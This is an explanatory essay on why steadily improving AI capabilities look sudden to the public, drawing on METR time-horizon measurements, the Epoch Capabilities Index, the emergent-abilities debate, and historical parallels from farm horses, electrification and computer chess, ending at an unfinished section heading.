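# Why steady progress in AI looks sudden to the public and to policymakers

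## How a steady trend can produce an abrupt event

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same tests and plotting the best score over time. On many tests, that score has risen for years along a fairly regular curve. The public has noticed this progress in bursts: in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion; in 2016, when a program beat one of the best players of the board game Go; after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022; and several times in 2025 and 2026. Governments have often acted only after one of these bursts. Progress can be both steady on the tests and sudden to the public, and much of the explanation is arithmetic.

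Programming in 2025 is a small example. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates each system by its time horizon. This is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts the time horizon of o3, which OpenAI released that April, at around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, at about five hours. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months between the two releases, which is somewhat faster than the seven-month average since 2019 but not a break in the trend.

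Many programmers still felt a sudden change. The November model, which people hailed as a "step-change", arrived alongside a major update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of that year's practical change to better harnesses rather than better models. A harness is the software around a model that lets it open files, run commands and try again.

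### Capability, availability, attention and use

Four separate things moved during those months, and people easily take one for another.

*Capability* is what a system can do in tests. The capability trend is how the best score by any system on a fixed measure changes over time. *Availability* is what people outside the laboratory can get, including the price, the interface and the harness. *Attention* is how much the public and officials notice. *Use* is how much work people give to AI systems.

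Capability, availability, attention and use need not grow in the same pattern. Capability grows inside companies in increments that outsiders don't see. Availability rises in steps because a company opens access on a particular day. Attention builds on itself, since people talk about what others are talking about. Use is held back by habit, lack of trust and the tedium of rearranging work. A better harness can raise availability sharply while the model inside it barely changes, and to users that feels like a smarter machine.

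The awareness lag is the time between when a capability is first measured and when it is widely noticed. The start of that lag is slightly imprecise because METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases, according to the notes to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A capability can therefore be on sale before anyone has published a measurement of it.

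### Thresholds and the ten-digit number

Suppose a system has to write a ten-digit number, and each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability p × p × p and so on, ten times over, or p¹⁰. Now add a user. By hand the job takes this person an hour. Handing it to the machine costs 20 minutes of instructing and checking, and a wrong answer costs another 90 minutes of finding the fault and redoing the work. (The costs are invented, but their structure is common.)

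| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that all ten are right | Average minutes per job for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 100 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 79 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 56 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 29 |

The second column rises slowly, from eight right digits to nearly ten, while success in the third column increases eightfold. The fourth column changes sign when p reaches about 0.94. Below that level the machine wastes the user's time, and above it the machine saves time. A threshold is a level of capability at which a task becomes possible, reliable or worth paying for. If the time involved were the same for a thousand users, they would all ignore the machine at 0.94 and all adopt it at 0.95. Real users differ, so the switch is spread over months or years. A product launch shortens that period because everyone gets the better version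 in the same week.

The same arithmetic links reliability to task length. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, which falls to one half at about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 138 at 99.5%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task that the system finishes half the time. A steady proportional fall in errors, which barely shows on a chart of accuracy, therefore produces exponential growth in the length of feasible tasks.

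The toy model is only a rough guide, because real tasks don't behave like independent coin tosses. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also correct some of their mistakes. Some of the steepness remains, because a long job still fails if any indispensable part of it fails.

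A more serious objection is that a threshold in usefulness need not produce a jump in value for money. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, makes this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities). Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so the buyer gets a much better but much more expensive gun, and value for money hardly jumps. The argument is theoretical, as the group admits, and it assumes that manufacturers can see the threshold and aim at it. That assumption fits guns better than general AI models, because one round of training improves thousands of tasks at once and the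 developer doesn't know which of them are about to become worth delegating.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Its scores can't register differences between systems that fail every task or between systems that complete nearly all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Much later models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems, which now tends to happen within years or even months of its introduction. Scores typically follow an S-curve,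 staying flat at first, then rising steeply and levelling off near the maximum, so steady progress looks like a leap to readers who first see the benchmark during the steep part and like stagnation to those who see it at the top.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of tasks on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. This pattern set off a long argument. If abilities really appeared this abruptly, nobody could predict the next one by studying smaller models.

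In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from the scoring. The error rate on each token (the word fragments in which models write) falls slowly as models grow, but a score that requires the whole answer to be correct turns this slow fall into something like a step. The computer scientist Andrew Ng illustrated the point with a ten-digit number in a letter entitled *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. If researchers count correct digits instead of correct numbers, the improvement is gradual. Ng found this reassuring, concluding that harmful abilities will also grow gradually and that people who monitor the systems will have plenty of time to spot them.

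In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities do start to improve sharply once a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls below a certain level, and that on some tasks this happens even with continuous scoring. So the choice of metric explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Forecasting also remains hard. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that predictions of benchmark scores are especially poor before the steep part of the S-curve begins.

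Ng's reassurance also depends on someone tracking the measure that improves smoothly. A phone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless to the person who needs it, so the all-or-nothing score is the correct one for that person. The mirage argument mostly explains the jump, but the jump is just as large for people who see only the finished answer.

### Two rulers for the same progress

Because single benchmarks saturate, researchers have built longer rulers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho and colleagues set out the method. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

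score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 known scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. The zero point is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, and the published index uses rescaled units.

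The calculation uses neither dates nor computing power, yet the capability of the leading models rises in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. At this rate, and with a slope of 4 chosen for illustration, the formula gives yearly scores on a single benchmark of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The score rises from 10% to 90% in two years, even though capability grows at the same rate throughout.

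Time horizons begin from the clock. METR assembled about 230 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and paid skilled people to do them under timed conditions. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where no usable time exists. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula:

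probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. It is nearly the ECI equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system works alone. The system is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The horizon doesn't cover all two-hour jobs, because the tasks are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and the human comparison is closer to a new hire than to somebody who knows the project. It also depends heavily on the success rate required. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one. If both keep doubling at the long-run rate, systems will complete tasks of a given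 length half the time about two years before they complete them 80% of the time. In the meantime, sceptics and enthusiasts can draw different conclusions from the same system.

The ECI and the time horizon agree rather well. Ho and colleagues found that a simple conversion, horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58) in minutes, where C is the capability score, accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under this conversion, a linear rise in capability produces exponential growth in the horizon. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, comes out at just under four minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, at about three hours (METR's direct measurement was two hours and 17 minutes). The small model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them in capability but only about a seventh of the way in minutes.

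Which shape is the true one? I can't be settled by looking harder at the charts.

Equal steps on the ECI are set by its S-shaped formula, and equal steps on the time horizon are equal numbers of minutes, so neither scale shows how much more able a system has become. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, which treats a doubling of task length as a doubling of ability. Taken literally, that would make the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from five hours to twelve in two and a half months, larger than all previous progress. People are also poor at judging exponential growth by eye. Measures can also diverge. OpenAI's 2026 data on how well its models predict text depart from their earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår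 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has offered a tentative explanation for this mismatch.

### What survives the criticism of the time-horizon chart

The horizon chart has itself become a public event. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". During 2026, statisticians and METR's own staff carefully critiqued it.

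The most obvious weakness of METR's time-horizon measure is its shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported, and METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could drop more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure to about seven hours. The human times are also noisy, with 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length.

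Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found almost no rise between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. Some of the apparent speed in the GPT-4 era came from models moving through this range, where longer tasks were barely harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and when they plotted their own estimate of ability, suitably rescaled, it almost coincided with METR's original points.

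*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenges the exponential trend more directly. It fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and finds that the turning point, after which growth slows, had already passed in June 2025. The S-curve fits much more closely than METR's exponential, but the paper measures error in raw minutes, which gives the newest models most of the weight. The curve has also held up poorly. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, and the best horizon in June 2025 was around two hours, so the implied ceiling was near four. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above that, and METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the preprint. The paper also argues, more modestly and correctly, that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and that past data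 alone cannot rule out a plateau.

The rate of growth has held up best under checking. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. METR's stronger human testers may have taken the harder tasks, a possible bias that hasn't been tested and could change the estimated doubling time.

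Critics have a stronger case when they question how far any of this carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and an updated chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Gains continued along an exponential on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. The chart is decent evidence of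 steady, fast growth on checkable software tasks, but weak evidence about the exact level of any one model and weaker evidence about how much of an office's work that model could take over.

### Measuring suddenness in years

A chart's shape can't show whether an advance was sudden, because the same progress can look straight or explosive depending on the scale. AI Impacts offers a better test, which is whether the advance pushed a measure of progress substantially above what extrapolating from the past would predict. The group calls such an advance a discontinuity and measures its size by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, it found a discontinuity of a little over five years in computer chess in 2007. Discontinuities of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology. The group had verified around five when it wrote,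 including nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of mass.

Measuring a model's lead over the trend in years gives the same result on either scale. A model that arrives two years ahead of a straight line on the ECI is also two years ahead of the matching exponential for time horizons in hours. Opus 4.6, for example, raised the time horizon from five hours to twelve. That is about one and a quarter doublings, or nearly nine months of progress at the long-run rate, and it took two and a half months, so the excess is roughly half a year. Even the top of the confidence interval, 66 hours, would make it only about two years.

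The test still needs judgement. Somebody has to choose which stretch of the past counts as the trend, and if recent progress was faster, using it as the trend makes the same jump equal to fewer years of progress. The measure also has to be one that people were already trying to improve. AI Impacts excludes cases where a quantity goes from zero to something, since the first unit of any new product would count as infinitely many years of progress. It also discounts narrow counts. For example, when Apple releases a new version of its operating system, the number of people using that version shoots up that day, while the number of people using operating systems hardly changes. User figures for a newly launched AI product are like the count for that one version. They can break every record in a week when AI capabilities improve no faster than usual.

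## Engines, horses and the spread of earlier technologies

Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so people often look to older machines to see how steady progress can end in an upheaval. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in his short essay *Horses* (December 2025). Steam engines date from around 1700 and improved steadily for two centuries, while horses kept most of their work. Jones writes that 90% of the horses in the United States then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The essay also uses chess ratings as an example, and it suggests that human workers may now be in the position horses were in before the decline.

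The quiet period Jones describes was real, and more striking than Jones suggests. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose almost sixfold during the age of steam, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, according to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 farm census. The forum essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why. Railways eliminated some of the horses' work at once. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains stopped at stations, and horses had to take the goods and passengers the rest of the way. Horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

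### Counting the horses

Jones's 90% doesn't match the census. These are the counts of horses and mules on farms in the 48 adjoining states, with averages worked out from them:

| Census | Horses and mules | Average loss per year since the previous row | Average rate of decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | – | – |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 620,000 | 2.8% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 500,000 | 3.0% |
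| 1950 | 7.6 million | 630,000 | 5.9% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 490,000 | 9.4% |

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell 60% between 1930 and 1950. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* also shows a 60% fall for horses alone. The farm census leaves out horses in towns, but there were fewer than two million of those by 1920, too few to raise the fall to nearly 90%. The number did fall by nearly 90%, but over the longer period from 1920 to 1959.

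Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, described an accelerating decline in the number of these animals: 44% in the two decades to 1940, 46% in the next ten years and 57% in the eight years to 1958. But the yearly loss was nearly constant, at about half a million animals for four decades. The percentages grew mainly because that loss came out of a shrinking herd.

Breeding had collapsed much earlier. Between 1920 and 1925 the number of horses on farms fell by 17%, while the number under two years old fell by 57%, from 2.5 million to 1.1 million. At that rate of breeding, farmers could have maintained a herd of 16 million only if the average horse lived for about 30 years. The number of young horses was therefore a better early warning in 1925 than the total. The farm slump after the First World War probably explains part of the fall in breeding, but the fall is also consistent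 with an earlier shift to tractors. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, treats buying a tractor as a decision about replacing capital and concludes that the shift came far sooner than people had generally thought.

### Why replacement can outrun improvement

Forty years is still short next to the two centuries of improvement before it, and a little arithmetic shows how this can happen without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose the cost of ploughing an acre by tractor falls by 3% a year. Farms differ, so the one best suited to a tractor switches when the cost is still twice as high as the level at which the least suited one switches. The whole changeover then takes as long as the cost takes to halve, which is about 23 years. More generally, if R is the ratio between the highest and lowest switching costs and g is the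 yearly rate of decline, the changeover takes roughly

T = ln(R)/g years.

The time that the cost had already been falling doesn't appear in the formula. It could be 20 years or 200. (The 3% and the factor of two are invented.)

Csorba cites a 1943 study in which tractors cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs on Southern farms by up to half compared with mules.

Economists often answer worries about replacement with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even a worker who is worse at everything should do whatever they are least bad at. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this didn't save the horse. In its example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling and the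 tractor gives up ten. So the horse should plough, which frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if the profit on those ten ton-miles is less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930, but this only slowed the horse's decline.

A tractor is also of little use without fuel, implements and somebody who can mend it. Southeast AgNet (2026) describes how farmers had to learn about engines and repairs as well as driving. Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms encouraged tractor buying and that tractors in turn encouraged larger farms, while rural markets and institutions adjusted to the new machines. Each purchase therefore made the next one a little easier. The same process can make the older technology less useful, even if it works as well as it ever did. A reader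 of the forum essay commented that cities have rebuilt their roads for cars, and there is nowhere to tie up a horse outside the supermarket.

These complementary goods take time to arrive, which helps explain why the changeover wasn't faster. Early tractors couldn't do every job, so many farmers who bought one kept their horses or mules as well. In 1940, according to figures the forum essay takes from Olmstead and Rhode, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and only 5% had a tractor and no animals. The number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered the 4.1 million horses and mules. Csorba reports that about a third of farms still used a draft animal on at least one day in 1956, though most of them did so on fewer than ten days. Many small cotton and tobacco farms in the South couldn't afford a tractor.

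### Electric motors and home computers

People noticed electricity early, but much of its economic effect took decades to arrive. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Devine (1983) calculates that steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery at that time. In 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78% of that capacity. Devine calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use.

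The delay had a lot to do with buildings. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts carried its power to machines on several floors, all at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor still had the belts, the floors and the single speed. The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines to suit the work, which meant a new layout and often a new factory. That gain came late. David and Wright's *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* reports that American manufacturing output, relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year until 1929. This measure rose more in that decade than in the previous three combined.

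Home computers spread faster, but still took more than 20 years to reach half of American households. Ready-made models went on sale in the United States in 1977. Surveys by the US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of households in 1984, 37% in 1997 and 51% in 2000.

American farms took about 40 years to lose nearly all their horses, and American factories took about 45 years to go from their first electric motor to nearly four-fifths of capacity. Although these periods are similar, the horse is usually presented as an example of rapid change and the factory as an example of delay. Much of the contrast comes from where the accounts begin, since Jones starts when the horses were already disappearing and historians of electricity start at the invention.

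### Jumps that were real

Some advances did far exceed the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It measured discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two a year, a jump to 800 now is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

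Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. Many of the early records are sparse or noisy, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump of 100 years or more that passed this test. This share is best read as an upper limit, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large discontinuities were more common than she had previously believed.

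Ten events produced the clear jumps of a century or more:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

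Most of these were leaps in one feature of a product, such as its size or speed, rather than in its overall value. If weaker cases are included, trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons raised explosive power per unit of weight from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times that of TNT, yet the group found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

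The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is closer to the cases in AI, because steady progress on one measure produced a jump on another. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, but its range was far too short. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years without affecting the record. When two British airmen, Alcock and Brown, made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts puts their flight 351 years ahead of the trend for military payloads.

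Missiles had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must first reach around 7,000 knots. The first one to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record for crossing the ocean by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted this. The trend in rocket speeds was a better guide than the ocean-crossing record, which didn't yet include any rockets.

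Grace also observed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, although she describes it as a quick observation that needs checking. Famous innovations do not always cause large discontinuities. Penicillin caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, and neither did AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, in the error rate on its benchmark.

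### Will slow adoption hold back AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the path of electricity. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative economic effects to take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that this forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Many of the limits lie outside the technology, in habits, organisations and laws. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

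ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, an apparent exception to the slow spread of earlier technologies. It could spread quickly because hundreds of millions of people already had the phone or computer and internet connection needed to use it, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to adopt new technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a technology without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The guide does accept that AI feels different from earlier technologies. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers and connections became cheaper.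 A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, even if they mostly decide not to.

Part of this reply is now out of date. The guide notes that ChatGPT apparently only doubled its users in the year after it reached 100 million, but by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure for working hours is better evidence because it measures how much people use AI at work, but it describes an early stage of adoption and can't show that the rest will take decades.

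The example of the "thinking" models also suggests that adoption can be fast. The guide reports that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, began to choose automatically when to use them. Hardly any of those users had to learn a new skill or reorganise their work. OpenAI changed a default setting, and most of them began using a capability they had ignored for nearly a year. Hospitals and courts can't change their procedures that way, so the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take are more plausible there than for work that people already do through software.

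## Chess computers and the defeat of Kasparov in 1997

Jones's other example, chess, allows a closer test than horses do, because people and machines are rated on the same scale. On 11 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. For the public, that was the day machines overtook people at chess. Machines' ratings had risen fairly steadily over the previous four decades, and no program for ordinary computers was rated above the best human until nine years later.

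### What a rating difference means

The Elo system turns the gap between two players' ratings into a forecast. If one player is d points ahead, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so the expected score is a share of the points, not of games won. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%. A beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average tournament player about 1500. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual levels above that as 2200 for a master, 2500 for a grandmaster and 2600 for a strong grandmaster.

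For decades the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year. A player rated 250 points above them has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−250/400)), or about 81%. If the player's rating stays the same, the two sides are level after five years, and after ten the player is 250 points behind, with an expected score of about 19%. The programs improve by the same amount every year, but the player goes from strong favourite to clear underdog.

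### Half a century from beginner to champion

The first complete chess program, from around 1957, had a rating of about 800, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That number comes from a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), and its original source is unclear. Later milestones are more reliable, and several appear in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) by Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

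| Year | Machine | Approximate rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 | beginner |
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | 1500 | average tournament player |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's program | 2000 | expert |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | master |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 | international master |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | grandmaster |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | over 2700 | contender for the world title |
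| 2006 | Rybka 1.2, on an ordinary computer | 2902 | above the highest human rating |

The climb in chess computers' ratings took about 49 years and averaged 43 points a year. These ratings come from different pools of opponents, so small differences between them mean little.

The most consistent record of progress in computer chess is the rating list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association kept from 1984 until the end of 2023. It was based on thousands of games between programs, played on standard hardware at tournament speed. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2418 in 1997 and 2935 in 2007. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that progress was fairly smooth between 1985 and 2007, at 50 points a year, and that very roughly half of the progress in computer chess came from faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that between 1984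 and 2018 the list shows no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

It does report a smaller jump in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points. The average since 1984 had been 57 points a year, so the list gained more than five years of progress in one year and ended up about four years ahead of its trend. (AI Impacts elsewhere reports a jump of a little over five years in 2007, which is probably the same jump without subtracting the year it took.) Grace found two causes. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the association moved some of its tests to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points. The leading programs had run on the same type of processor since 2001, so part of the jump came from seven years of hardware progress that the ratings had not yet reflected. Progress then slowed to an average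 of 23 points a year between 2008 and 2023.

The Swedish list is a less reliable guide to how programs compared with people, because its ratings come from games between programs. The association had to adjust the scale to match human results, and Chess Programming Wiki lists cuts of about 70 points in 1989 and 100 points in 2000. At a gain of 50 points a year, an error of 100 points moves the estimated date when programs passed the champion by two years.

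### Did it take ten years or fifteen?

Jones writes that over ten years, a grandmaster went from winning 90% of games against computers to losing 90% of them. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 90% is rated 382 points above the opponent, and one who scores 10% is rated 382 points below. The computers therefore gained about 760 points on the grandmaster, which would take about 15 years at 50 points a year, rather than ten.

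The Swedish list allows a more direct check. These are the expected scores of two human players against the program at the top of the list at the end of each year:

| Year | Best program | Grandmaster rated 2500 | Kasparov at his peak of 2851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 89% | 98% |
| 1998 | 2460 | 56% | 90% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 35% | 80% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 9% | 43% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 1% | 10% |

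The grandmaster's fall from about 90% to about 10% took 16 years. Kasparov's would have taken exactly ten, from 1998 to 2008, but no other ten-year period in the list has a large enough gain, and this one ends with the jump to new hardware. Jones's figure therefore fits the best player in the world during an unusual decade, but is too short for an ordinary grandmaster. The broader point still holds, because grandmasters could expect about 90% or better for the first 33 years of computer chess.

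### What the specialists expected

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, in a passage that appears in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. That was 29 years too early, as Kasparov did not lose until 1997. David Levy, an international master, came closer in 1986 by extending the trend in program ratings from 1967 to 1985. He arrived at 1994, three years early.

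Levy doesn't seem to have believed it. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to beat the world champion. The mean answer, excluding those who said never, was 2005, and the median was about 2000. Levy said 2014. These figures are from a book Levy co-wrote, as reported in an online discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993).

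Robert Hyatt, who worked on the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in that survey, but in the 1993 discussion he postponed his estimate to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years working on the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns beside it. Such a pawn can win or lose a game, and his program often failed to distinguish the two cases. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, four years after the discussion. Hyatt's detailed knowledge of the weaknesses of chess programs had made his forecast worse.

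Deep Thought's builders made the opposite mistake and expected a win too soon. Each extra half-move of search required examining about six times as many positions and had been adding about 200 rating points. A machine 1,000 times faster would search nearly four half-moves further, so Hsu and colleagues projected a gain of about 800 points, a rating of 3400 and victory over Kasparov perhaps as soon as 1992. But Regan describes earlier experiments with Belle in which each extra half-move added fewer points once the search was more than seven half-moves deep. Deep Blue also examined 200 million positions a second instead of the planned billion.

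Kasparov repeatedly had to raise his estimate of how strong a player a computer could beat. In January 1988, when a journalist asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (as translated in Winter's *Chess and Computers*). By 1990 he accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

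### How a match turns a small lead into a verdict

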